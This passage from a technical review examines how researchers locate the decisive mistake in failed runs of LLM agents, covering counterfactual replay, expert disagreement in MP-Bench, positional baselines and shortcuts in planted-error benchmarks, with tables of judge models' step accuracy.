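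both steps redone: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

one mistake kept, the other step redone: 0.30

both mistakes kept: 1

Keeping the Reader's mistake adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it comes first and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if it comes second. The Reader's share is the average, 0.455, and the Checker's share is the same. In a synthetic test of this kind, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45. The program's single-step estimates added up to more than the total effect because they counted the interaction twice. Shah tested the method only on small synthetic models with known causes, so there is no evidence yet of how well it diagnoses real agents.

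Shen and colleagues applied a related idea to real coding runs. They define V(h_t) as the agent's chance of success if it continues from the history h_t, which contains everything up to step t:

drop at step t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

The agent's chance of success is zero at the end of a failed run, so the drops add up to its chance at the start. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop, which in the invented example is step 4, where the chance falls from 70% to 20%.

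Shen and colleagues studied 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts. They ran 15,576 continuations, about 331 per run. Four judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) read each run and named its first mistake, if they found one. Seven of their 188 answers matched the measured decisive step. For 107 of the 162 steps they named, the continuations showed no drop in the agent's success rate. The results were similar for 60 failed runs by a second, weaker agent.

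These numbers are weaker evidence against the judges than they look. Shen and colleagues asked for the first mistake, so a harmless one was a valid answer. They also estimate that their procedure finds the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, so no single step accounted for most of the loss.

A drop also measures something different from the effect of a correction. Suppose the Reader misreads the 2024 figure nine times out of ten. With the 90% and 20% success rates from the example, its chance of success before step 4 is already only 27%:

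0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

The misreading lowers the agent's chance of success from 27% to 20%, a drop that would be easy to miss. Correcting the step would raise the chance to 90%. A judge that blamed this step would be right under the counterfactual definition, even though the misreading hardly changed the agent's chance of success.

Shen and colleagues also estimated the effect of abandoning a run and restarting the task with the steps that remained. If a controller could restart at the best measured point, average success would rise from 44% to 57%. Restarting where a judge reported a mistake lowered success by 3 to 8 points. Poor localization explains only part of this drop. The two GPT-6 models also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, so a controller that acted on these reports would abandon runs that were about to succeed.

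### The argument for executed counterfactuals

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a judge that only reads a finished run can't distinguish what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. Agents often skip a check in successful runs too, so a skipped check in a failed run doesn't prove that the skip mattered. They want researchers to restore a state from the middle of the run, change only the suspected part of the history that the agent sees, and let the same agent continue. They would still accept a judge that reads logs if its answers had proved accurate on a representative set of cases tested this way.

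Re-running an agent without its error can be difficult because deleting an action from the agent's history doesn't undo it. If the agent has already refunded the wrong customer, the money remains paid, and the agent would continue from a history that doesn't match what happened. To test the full effect of the refund, an experimenter has to return both the agent and its environment to their state before the refund.

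Existing methods also differ in how they return to a step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the AgentDebug paper, by Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), doesn't explain how the method restarts a run. REFLECT, by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), adds a repair message to a recorded conversation and runs the agent again. It has controls with a placebo message and with a repair at the wrong step, while DoVer's success rates have no such controls. However, REFLECT's repaired runs use temperature 0 and its controls use 0.2, so the message is not the only difference between them. TraceElephant's three-step re-runs are another method of this kind. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the papers on these methods reported how often a restored run matched the original when nothing had changed.

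One experiment tested whether copies of a run restored from a save match the original, using 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program, with no language model, chose the actions. The copies differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Copies restored from the same save all agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the fault. The save had left out the position of the random number generator, and adding it removed every difference.

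The final grade was the same in every case, so the test does not show that imperfect restoration leads to wrong diagnoses. It is still a reason to check that a replay matches the original run, as the newer experiments do. ReplayRCA requires every observation to match. Shen and colleagues compared each replayed step with the recording and rejected 26% of the runs they tried, mostly because commands had printed values that change with each execution. The remaining runs provide better evidence, but they come from tasks and tools that behave predictably enough to repeat.

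## When experts disagree about which step to blame

Replay can test a diagnosis, but most benchmarks with human labels still record one gold step per failed run and count every other answer as wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Yeonjun In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failed run often has several defensible causes, so these benchmarks mark reasonable answers wrong. It concludes that the low scores reported since Who&When mostly reflect how researchers built the benchmarks, and that models are better at the task than those scores suggest. The evidence that runs have several defensible causes is much stronger than the evidence that models are better than their scores suggest.

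### Several defensible causes

A team of agents can usually reach the same goal by different routes, so people who read a failed run compare it with a route they consider correct. For example, In and colleagues describe two analysts who blame different steps in the same log, although neither has misread it. One expects the team to search the web first, while the other accepts starting with code. In the invented run about company revenue, an analyst who thinks every figure needs a second source might blame the Planner for abandoning its search at step 7. An analyst who trusts an official annual report would see nothing wrong with that step.

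Ma and colleagues found that two agents shared the fault in five of the 14 Who&When runs whose labels they considered uncertain. In one, the Orchestrator told the WebSurfer to choose a year in a calendar that had no way to select one. The WebSurfer clicked on something unrelated and didn't report the problem. When Ma and colleagues re-ran failed tasks with corrections, they also found that several corrections could each make the same task succeed.

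Naagarajan and Streif looked for a decisive step without relying on human judgment. The customer-service tasks in τ-bench end in a database state, so a program can replay the agent's changes and check after each one whether the correct actions could still reach the required state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained a change that made that state unreachable. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. The share ranged from none of 30 airline failures by a Mistral agent to 87.4% of 199 telecom failures by GPT-4.1 in the newer τ²-Bench. The test detects only irreversible damage, so a run with no such change may still contain a step whose correction would have led to success. But for many failures, the choice of gold step is clearly a convention.

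### How MP-Bench records disagreement

To measure the disagreement, In and colleagues built MP-Bench, a set of 289 runs from 121 system configurations. Magentic-One produced 169 of the runs, which average 33 steps, and teams built by CaptainAgent produced the other 120, which average 8. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, as in Who&When.

For MP-Bench, the researchers hired three experts through the freelance platform Upwork. Each had at least five years of experience in AI, passed a technical interview and labelled trial runs that the researchers checked. The experts then labelled all 289 runs independently, which took about 346 hours in total. For every step, they recorded whether it was "failure-inducing", and if so, why and what the agent should have done instead. Who&When's experts discussed their doubtful labels until they agreed, but MP-Bench keeps the disagreements. It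 ranks the steps in each run by how many experts marked them and leaves out steps that nobody marked.

Of the ranked steps, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%.

These figures measure disagreement about individual actions, not directly about the cause of a failure. The written guide asked the experts to label each action correct or incorrect and to mark every repetition of the same mistake. In the invented run, two experts could agree that the misread figure at step 4 caused the failure but disagree about whether the Analyst should have been suspicious of 60% growth, and MP-Bench would record a disagreement at step 5.

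The 60% figure also appears to exclude the steps that no expert marked, on which the experts agreed. When one or two of three experts mark a step, two of the three pairs disagree about it. The published shares therefore imply an average disagreement of 56% among steps that at least one expert marked, which is consistent with a maximum of about 60%.

Experts may also agree on the main cause even when the share of unanimous steps is low. If every run had six marked steps, and the three experts agreed on exactly one of them, the unanimous share would be 16.7%, almost the same as in MP-Bench. The paper doesn't report how many runs contain at least one unanimous step, which would be more informative. The observed share is probably well above chance. If each expert marked a random 15% of steps, all three would have marked less than 1% of the ranked steps.

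### Scoring a ranked list

The model judges in MP-Bench use the all-at-once procedure, with numbered steps and no reference answer, and list every mistake they find. Each judge reads a run three times at temperature 1, a setting at which its answers vary. MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many of the three answers include them, then compares this ranking with the experts' ranking.

They use a measure called nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives the most credit for putting the most widely marked steps first. Let c_i be the number of experts who marked the step in place i of a list. In the measure's usual form, the score for the first K places is:

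DCG@K = sum over i = 1 to K of g(c_i) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@K = DCG@K of the judge's list / DCG@K of the experts' list

Linear gain is g(c) = c. Exponential gain is g(c) = 2^c − 1, so a step marked by one, two or three experts is worth 1, 3 or 7 points, respectively, before the reduction for its place in the list.

Suppose all three experts reviewing the invented run mark the slip about June at step 2 and the misread figure at step 4. Two mark the Checker's approval at step 6, and one marks the abandoned search at step 7. With exponential gain, the experts' own list scores 7 + 7/1.58 + 3/2 + 1/2.32, or about 13.3 points. A judge that lists steps 4, 6 and 2, in that order, scores 12.4 points, which gives an nDCG of 0.93.

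A judge that names only step 4 scores 0.52, and so does one that names only the harmless slip about June. The scores are the same because the experts marked incorrect actions, so their consensus depends on how plainly wrong a step is, not on how much it mattered. A judge that lists five of the eight steps at random would score 0.50 on average.

### What the models scored

The table shows nDCG for the first five places, followed by a score from 1 to 10 for the reasons that the models gave.

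| Judge | Magentic-One: exponential | Magentic-One: linear | Magentic-One: reasons | CaptainAgent: exponential | CaptainAgent: linear | CaptainAgent: reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | 0.31 | 0.42 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 7.95 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 8.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 7.62 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 8.25 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 7.51 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 7.92 |
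| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 7.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 7.78 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.53 | 7.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 7.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.39 | 6.11 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6.54 |

Most of the models clearly beat random guessing, even on the long Magentic-One runs. The exception is o3-mini, which on the CaptainAgent runs scored only slightly above random with exponential gain and slightly below random with linear gain. Nevertheless, In and colleagues write that every model scored substantially above random.

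The paper doesn't explain how its random guesser worked. The guesser's exponential score on Magentic-One runs rises only from 0.13 to 0.15 when the whole list counts instead of the first five places, which suggests that it listed only a few steps. Extra wrong steps at the end of a list don't lower nDCG, so a guesser that listed every step would do much better when the whole list counts. Scores for the first five places are therefore the safer comparison.

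GPT-5.1 graded the models' reasons by comparing them with the experts' explanations, which it had also merged into one text per step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 ranked the models in a similar order when they did the grading, so GPT-5.1's bias towards its own answers is unlikely to explain the results. However, there is no baseline for what a vague but plausible reason would score. The grader also compares two explanations of the same step, so the average presumably covers only steps that both the model and an expert marked. That would explain how o3-mini could score 7.37 on runs where its choice of steps was close to random. The models can often explain a mistake once they have found it, but these scores don't show whether they can find it.

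### Does repeated sampling explain the scores?

Some measures rise with the number of guesses allowed, even when the guesses are random. In a 33-step run with six acceptable answers, one random guess has an 18% chance of naming one of them. Three different random guesses have a 46% chance of including at least one, and ten have a 91% chance.

The nDCG score for five places is less vulnerable to this. Once a random guesser has filled the five places, further random answers don't improve its expected score. A model that lists only two or three mistakes per answer could still gain from more answers, because they could fill the empty places. Also, In and colleagues didn't give the random guesser the same number of attempts as the models. Raising the number of answers from three to ten improved the models' scores on Magentic-One runs by 0.03 to 0.06. On CaptainAgent runs, the change ranged from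 a slight loss for GPT-5.1 to a gain of 0.06 for Qwen3-8B.

The paper doesn't report a score for a single answer from a single model, so the closest substitute is the score at temperature 0, where a model's three answers should be nearly identical. Over all 289 runs, GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 at temperature 0 and 0.53 at temperature 1. The scores of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-oss-120B each changed by less than 0.01. Only Qwen3-8B, by far the smallest of the five, improved clearly, from 0.39 to 0.46. Repeated sampling therefore doesn't explain why most of the models beat chance. Because these models scored about as well with nearly identical answers, the results also weaken the claim that sampling works by bringing out different perspectives.

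In and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 often gave different answers about the same run. They take this as further evidence that failures have several valid causes, though an unreliable judge would also give inconsistent answers. Answers varied more between models than between repeated attempts by one model, and combining answers from different models helped a little. One answer from each of three models gave scores of 0.48 to 0.50 on Magentic-One runs, while the best single model reached 0.44 with three answers.

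### Do single labels explain the low scores?

MP-Bench's results look much better than the original Who&When results, but the scoring rule is only one of the differences. The models are also newer than GPT-4o, the prompt asks for every mistake, and the steps are numbered. Ma and colleagues found that numbering the steps by itself greatly improved GPT-4o's step accuracy on Who&When. A fair test of the scoring rule would score the same answers twice, once against all the experts' labels and once against a single gold step per run, but In and colleagues don't report one. Even with single labels, the best of the newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested on Who&When scored far above chance.

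If disagreement between experts were the main obstacle, models should do much better where the experts agree. The paper gives no separate results for the steps that all three experts marked, but exponential gain gives those steps more weight than linear gain does. When scores are rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect list gets 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.36 with exponential gain and 0.45 with linear gain on Magentic-One runs, and 0.69 and 0.66 on CaptainAgent runs. This comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the agreed steps in long runs were easier to rank first.

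Disputed labels lower scores. Among the 29 runs that Ma and colleagues reviewed, GPT-5 matched the gold step in 53% of the 15 runs whose labels they accepted and 7% of the 14 whose labels they doubted. The gap is large, but it comes from few runs. Even when the reviewers accepted the label, GPT-5 missed the gold step almost half the time.

The customer-service runs in TrajErrBench, the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, are a larger test. Annotators agreed on the gold step much more closely there than in TraceElephant, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues (0.91 versus 0.64, corrected for chance). Airlines and shops have written policies, so annotators can often check an action against a rule instead of judging which strategy was reasonable. The best method still found only about half of the gold steps. Disagreement between experts can explain very little of the remaining error, even if seeing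 models' suggestions somewhat inflated the annotators' agreement.

Experts can also disagree when the work isn't divided among several agents. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) studies written reasoning about physics and mathematics. In an early round with 18 pieces of reasoning, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. Counting answers one step apart as agreement raised the second figure to 64%. Some of this disagreement is probably about where a mistake begins, which matters much less to a developer than a disagreement about strategy.

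When models have to choose one cause of a failure, they often choose the same one. For *ReCast*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each named a root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All valid answers agreed in 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed in another 346 (23%). People reviewed the remaining 384. The agreement suggests that many failures have one step that stands out, but it doesn't prove that the models were right, because they may share biases.

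### One step to fix first

A developer who accepts that a run had four faults still has to choose which one to fix first. For this reason, In and colleagues rank the steps and recommend starting with those that have the most agreement. This sensibly avoids wasting time on a disputed fault, but the most obvious mistake may be harmless, like the slip about June.

A diagnosis of one critical step can be useful even if the run has other faults. Qi and colleagues turned TrajDebug's diagnosis of each failed run into guidance for another attempt at the same task, which improved success by 10.8% on average. Applying lessons from a small set of earlier failures to new tasks improved success by 5.7%. The guidance both located and explained the mistake, so the step number alone doesn't account for the improvement.

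Benchmarks can also record several contributing steps without ranking them. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) does this for failed runs from MCP-Atlas, in which agents use external tools. Its annotators mark every step that meaningfully pushed the run towards failure, such as a tool call with the wrong arguments. This suits runs with several faults, which are common. Naagarajan and Streif count more than one marked error in 81.1% of 143 TRAIL runs. Benchmark designers can also avoid the disagreement by planting errors themselves, so that they know the answer in advance, but this covers only the mistakes they chose to insert.

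Accepting more answers also makes guessing easier. If four of the eight steps in the invented run count as correct, a judge that picks a step at random is right half the time. A benchmark that accepts several causes therefore has to report the chance rate for its own answer key. Comparing judges with the chance rate for a single correct step would make them all look better than they are.

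## Scores compared with rules that never read the run

If the steps labelled as the cause of failure tend to fall near the end of a run, a judge that simply favours late steps will beat random guessing, and so will a rule that always names the last step. Naagarajan and Streif audited five benchmarks, divided into 14 groups of runs, to measure how much of the reported accuracy such rules can match.

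### Positional lift

A *positional baseline* chooses a step by its place in the run and ignores what happened there. The audit uses three, which always name the first, the middle or the last step. In the eight-step invented run about company revenue, they name steps 1, 5 and 8, so all three miss the misread figure at step 4. The *positional lift* of a method f is

L = Acc(f) − A_pos

where Acc(f) is the method's step-level accuracy and A_pos is the accuracy of the best of the three rules on the same runs.

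Picking the best rule after seeing every gold step inflates its score through luck, particularly in small groups of runs. Naagarajan and Streif therefore also choose the rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, averaging over 2,000 random splits. On Who&When's 126 generated runs, this lowers the baseline from 15.9% to about 14%. The average change is about one point, and no lift changes sign.

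A positive lift shows that a method used something besides these three positions, but a negative lift doesn't show that it ignored the run. In Who&When Pro's 168 runs by DeepVideoDiscovery, an agent that searches video clips, Xu and Gao found that always naming the final step was right 73.2% of the time, while GPT-4.1 was right 66.1% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored lower because it missed 39 errors at the final step, yet it found 27 of the 45 errors that were elsewhere. On runs by a second video agent, EVA, GPT-4.1 did behave like the rule. It named the final step in 744 of 748 runs, although the gold step came one step earlier in 348 of them.

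The comparison also somewhat favors the rules, because choosing the best one requires labelled runs, while a judge working only from a prompt has no information about where the labels tend to fall.

### GPT-4o on Who&When

The table gives step-level accuracy in percent. For the fixed-step column, Naagarajan and Streif tried a larger family of rules in an appendix, such as "always name the second step". They again chose the rule on one half of the runs and scored it on the other.

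| Runs | Random step | Best of the three rules | Best fixed step | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated (126) | 12.0 | 15.9 (first) | 26.0 (second) | 30.2 |
| Magentic-One (58) | 4.2 | 12.1 (last) | 13.4 (ninth) | 17.2 |

GPT-4o's lift is 14 points on the generated runs and 5 points on the Magentic-One runs. The 5-point lift is a difference of ten correct answers against seven, which could easily be chance.

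Naagarajan and Streif are inconsistent about whether the first figure could also be due to chance. They mark doubtful results in their main table and leave this one unmarked, but they write in the text that the interval does not separate it from the baseline. The appendices don't settle the matter. The table of intervals in one appendix is blank for this result. In another, they count eight comparisons whose intervals exclude zero, and all eight appear to involve mathematics problems, which supports the statement in the text.

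The published percentages allow a rough check of whether GPT-4o's lead over the always-first rule is due to chance. GPT-4o was right on 38 of the 126 runs and the rule on 20. The least favourable case for GPT-4o is that the two were never right on the same run, which leaves 58 runs where exactly one was right. If they were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 38–20 would arise less than 3% of the time, and even less often if both were right on some runs. The lead is probably real, although it might not remain significant after correcting for the audit's many comparisons.

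The choice of rule matters more than this dispute. Always naming the second step is right in 26% of the generated runs, which cuts GPT-4o's lead from 14 points to about 4. (The appendix reports this drop for a different method, but the 14-point lead is GPT-4o's.) The rule also scores slightly higher than the best method in the original Who&When paper.

GPT-4o's score also depends heavily on the set-up. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* tested the three original procedures on half of the runs. GPT-4o scored 15–22% on generated runs and 5–14% on Magentic-One runs, and some of those scores are below those of the simple rules. The audit's judge read numbered steps, which probably explains part of its advantage. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and supplied the reference answer, GPT-4o reached 40% and 21%, above every rule in the table.

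### What beats the rules

Naagarajan and Streif also ran the original Who&When code unchanged, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. With the all-at-once procedure and the reference answer, Qwen found the gold step in 15.1% of generated runs and 5.2% of Magentic-One runs, so it beat neither always-first nor always-last. They note that these scores are close to the published GPT-4o scores of 12.5% and 5.3%. But the models are so different that the match may be a coincidence.

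The step-by-step procedure scored 4.0% on generated runs, compared with 25.5% in the original paper. The code accepts a step as the mistake only if the judge's reply begins with a fixed affirmative phrase, and the 7B model often answered in another format or flagged nothing. Naagarajan and Streif rightly draw no conclusion from that result. The re-test shows that the original all-at-once procedure is weak with a small model, but it provides little evidence about how well the procedure would work with a better one.

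Several specialist systems beat the rules. The researchers couldn't re-run them, so they used the published accuracies and allowed for chance in both the method's score and the baseline. Six of the ten published results beat the rules by this test. The highest, RAFFLES's 51.6% on generated runs, is 3.2 times the score from always naming the first step and twice the score from always naming the second. On Magentic-One runs, the two best results, 29.3% and 27.6%, passed narrowly, while the best original Who&When score was lower than the score from always naming the last step.

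In six of the 30 comparisons run for the audit itself, the judge beat its baseline after correction for multiple tests. All six involved finding the first wrong step in solutions to mathematics problems from ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-7B passed on all four sets of problems, scoring 32–52%, compared with 18–23% for the best positional rule. A small model can therefore clearly beat the baseline when the task suits it, so the audit's poor results on agent runs are not simply due to an impossible standard.

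On TRAIL's longer runs, by contrast, a GPT-4o judge identified the exact gold step in none of 143 runs, while the positional rules reached 10% on one part of the benchmark and 3% on the other. The judge came within two steps of the gold step in 18% of the runs. It saw each step's name, status and attributes, and in most runs the gold step was one of several possible choices, so its exact-match score of zero probably understates how well it did.

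### SILENT-Bench: when the last step is nearly always right

Positional rules do best on SILENT-Bench. Naagarajan and Streif built this set of failed runs from τ-bench's customer-service tasks, with GPT-4o playing the customer. The gold step is the agent's first database change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the required final state. If replay finds no such change, the gold step is where the agent gave up.

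The table shows the results in percent. In the first three rows, the tested method picks the step where the agent's internal activations differ most from those in successful runs. In the last two rows, the method is a language-model judge.

| Agent and domain | Failed runs | Random step | Always last | Tested method | Lift over best rule (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, retail | 110 | 31 | 96 | 12 | −85 |
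| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 34 | 50 | 88 | 53 | −35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline | 39 | 14 | 67 | 31 | −36 |
| Gemma 2 27B, airline | 27 | 11 | 41 | 44 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, airline | 47 | 11 | 15 | 32 | +17 |

In the first three groups, most failures are omissions, in which the agent stops while it could still have succeeded. The labelling convention puts the gold step for these failures at or near the end of the run. That placement is reasonable, since an agent that carried on instead of handing the customer to a human might have finished the task. But the convention alone accounts for most of the last-step rule's success, so a high score in these groups is almost no evidence that a model can diagnose failures.

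The GPT-4o judge lost to always-last in all three groups because it tended to name an early step as the root cause. In the 32 failures by the 70B agent that had at least six steps, it named one of the first two steps 18 times and matched the gold step six times. It matched the gold step in all seven shorter runs, where early and late steps are nearly the same.

The positive lifts in the last two rows are weak evidence of skill. Gemma's comes from a single run, and Qwen's was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

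### Telling the judge where the label falls

Much of Mistral-Small-24B's error came from using a different definition. When the prompt stated the give-up convention, its match rate rose from 41% to 85% on the 8B agent's airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B agent's runs, and no answer went from right to wrong. Its average answer moved from 14% of the way through the run to 54% for the 8B agent, and from 28% to 73% for the 70B agent.

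With the new prompt, the judge got one fewer of the 8B agent's runs right than the rule that always picks the last step. So nearly all of its apparent failure on these runs came from a disagreement about what counts as the cause. This doesn't show that the judge understood the runs, because the new prompt also included a rough indication of where to look, and always picking the last step would have scored slightly higher.

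The 70B agent's runs are more informative because they are longer and all have at least two steps. Even when given the convention, the judge missed 69% of the gold steps, and always choosing the last step was right more than twice as often. The judge presumably made some of the remaining errors because it failed to find where the agent gave up.

### How often replay confirms a decisive step

When replay confirms the step at which success became impossible, the gold step doesn't depend on the give-up convention. Naagarajan and Streif confirmed such a step in 66 of 596 failures, and those 66 come from the first two rows below.

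| Agent | Benchmark and domain | Confirmed decisive step (%) | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | τ-bench airline | 36.4 | 154 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | τ-bench retail | 2.3 | 442 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | τ-bench airline | 25.6 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | τ-bench airline | 25.5 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | τ-bench airline | 14.8 | 27 |
| Mistral 24B | τ-bench airline | 0.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | τ²-bench retail | 63.3 | 60 |
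| GPT-4.1 | τ²-bench telecom | 87.4 | 199 |
| CoderForge 32B | SWE-bench Verified | 7.6 | 198 |

The share of runs counted as beyond rescue varies with both the agent and the domain, even when the other is held constant. For the coding runs, it also depends on the criterion used. The 7.6% figure counts runs in which, from some step onwards, the known repair no longer made the software pass its tests. When the researchers checked only whether the repair could still be applied to the files, 52.4% of the runs counted as beyond rescue.

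GPT-4.1's shares are much higher than the others, but no other agent ran on τ²-bench, so the table can't show whether the difference comes from the agent or the benchmark. Before using replay on a new domain, Naagarajan and Streif checked that it reproduced the benchmark's own verdicts on complete runs. They dropped τ²-bench's airline domain because replay agreed with only 80 of 100 verdicts.

They argue that the always-last rule scores well where few failures have a confirmed step, and they tested this on the 38 SILENT-Bench failures that have one. The best positional rule was right 44% of the time, against 42.5% for a random guess. This agrees with their argument, but a chance rate that high means many of the runs have only a step or two. The interval for the rule's score is also wide, from 29% to 61%.

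The table fits the argument less well. The 70B Llama agent and the Qwen agent have almost the same share of confirmed steps, yet always-last is right in 67% of the Llama agent's failures and 15% of the Qwen agent's. Naagarajan and Streif attribute Qwen's low figure to harmful actions, which account for 15 of its 47 failures. The other 32 are labelled at the point where the agent gave up, but always-last is right on only seven of the 47. In most of the 32, the agent must have continued past the labelled point, perhaps by writing to the customer after its last use of a tool. The rule's accuracy therefore depends on what an agent does after giving up as well as on how often it gives up.

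These results cover a few domains, and most come from runs by small open models, which often abandon tasks early. The gold steps in GPT-4.1's failures might be in quite different places, and the audit gives no positional baseline for those failures. The judges were GPT-4o and small open models, so the negative lifts are poor evidence about the best judges of 2026.

### Shortcuts in planted errors

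Gold steps can be easy to guess even in a benchmark with planted errors, which needs no give-up convention. On Who&When Pro, Xu and Gao tested a rule that names the last or the second-to-last step, whichever worked better on other runs by the same agent system. The rule named the correct step in 51.4% of the 6,257 text runs. Its accuracy ranged from zero for one system to 78.8% for MathChat.

Judges can look accurate when they are compared with a weak rule. *ReCast* reports that on a fifth of Who&When Pro's text runs, always choosing the first step scored 7% and random guessing scored 26%. Three models from 2026, Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 21–33% with the all-at-once procedure. That is well above the always-first rule but far below the late-step rule's 51.4%. With the step-by-step procedure, the models scored 60–64%, which is above both rules. The 51.4% comes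 from a different paper, which doesn't use exactly the same runs or count steps in the same way, but those differences are unlikely to reverse the all-at-once result.

AFTraj is harder to guess by position. The best fixed rule, always naming the fourth turn, is right in 25.8% of its failures, about half of GPT-4.1's 50.3%. But a simple classifier that scores each turn using only that turn's words also reached 50.3%. It was better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) and much worse on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). The two tied only because planted errors make up two thirds of the test, so a benchmark with more natural failures would put GPT-4.1 ahead.

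In Aegis, the task is to name every faulty agent in a run. A rule that blames every agent without reading the run scored 49.2 on F1, against 50.0 for GPT-4.1. On a stricter measure, which requires exactly the right set of agents, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. The rule did well on F1 because it found most of the faulty agents and F1 penalized it too little for blaming the others.

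The clearest shortcut is in Who&When Pro's 311 text runs by ALFAgent, which carries out household tasks in a text game. Who&When Pro planted an error in a run and then resumed it, but the later steps contained no written reasoning. The last step with any reasoning is the gold step in 310 of the 311 runs, so a rule can find it by checking only which steps contain reasoning. Always choosing the last or second-to-last step would not reveal this shortcut, since the better of those two rules is right on only two runs.

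Xu and Gao then trained two small Qwen models on these labels and tested them on runs from other tasks. Both found the gold step at least 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, without this training, found it 58.8% of the time. To find out what the trained models had learned, the researchers had another model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps after the error and left the error itself unchanged. The accuracy of the smaller trained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell to 2.3% in one training run and 0.6% in another. The larger one, with 8 billion, fell to 64.0% and 68.8%. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.

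The trained models had evidently relied on where the reasoning stopped. Positional lift would have made their skill look almost perfect, because the shortcut depends on missing text rather than on any of the three positions. A method that scores high after training on one benchmark's planted errors therefore needs to be tested on natural failures, or at least on runs without the same shortcut.

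## What newer models and purpose-built methods add

Since the first results on Who&When, researchers have tried several ways to raise step accuracy. *AgenTracer* trains a small model for the task. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a general model to search for the failure by following the dependencies between steps. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues) has the judge list suspect steps before giving a verdict. SOAP, the method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, scores each step from a model's internal activations instead of using a written verdict.

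### Step accuracy from 2025 to late 2026

All scores in the table are exact step accuracy, in percent. A question mark means it is unclear whether the judge saw the reference answer.

| Year | Method | Judge model | Reference answer | Generated | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Step-by-step | GPT-4o | no | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| 2025 | Step-by-step | GPT-4o | yes | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | All-at-once, numbered steps | GPT-4o | yes | 40 | 21 |
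| 2025 | All-at-once | Claude Sonnet 4 | ? | 38.8 | 18.9 |
| 2025 | AgenTracer | AgenTracer-8B | ? | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| 2026 | SDBL (Sun and colleagues) | GPT-4o | no | 33.3 | 27.8 |
| 2026 | SDBL | DeepSeek-V3 | no | 39.7 | 27.8 |
| 2026 | FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | probably not | 46.0 | 25.9 |
| 2026 | FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | probably not | 38.0 | 29.1 |
| 2026 | TrajDebug | Qwen3-235B | ? | 48.4 | 22.4 |
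| 2026 | All-at-once | GPT-5.6 Luna | ? | 27.4 | 18.4 |
| 2026 | Step-by-step | GPT-5.6 Luna | ? | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| 2026 | ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | ? | 45.4 | 33.3 |

The runs differ slightly between rows. Sun and colleagues used 54 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, and *ReCast* used 124 of the 126 generated ones. The table omits SOAP because its scores come from random halves of the data, after tuning on other labelled runs. It also omits results that pick the best of several models separately for each group of runs, because that selection favours lucky scores. Examples are the best plain-judge results from Qi and colleagues (46.8% on generated runs and 27.6% on Magentic-One runs) and from Zheng and colleagues (52% and 39%).

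Even allowing for some luck, those last figures suggest that a good general model with an ordinary prompt can match most of the purpose-built methods. But newer models don't always score higher. GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, scored lower than GPT-4o did when Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and supplied the reference answer. None of the judges in the table is among the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the scores don't show how well the best current models can do.

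### AgenTracer-8B: training a small judge

AgenTracer-8B was trained on the failed runs in TracerTraj using reinforcement learning. The model reads a failed run, writes a diagnosis and receives a reward for how well the diagnosis matches the label. Training makes diagnoses with higher rewards more likely. *AgenTracer* describes the training as "multi-granular", which presumably means that the reward covers both the agent and the step.

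Training seems to help a small model a lot. In the figures that Rafi and colleagues quote from the AgenTracer paper, AgenTracer-8B, which was trained for this task, found 37.3% of gold steps in generated runs and 20.7% in Magentic-One runs. Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size without that training, found 5.6% and 3.5%.

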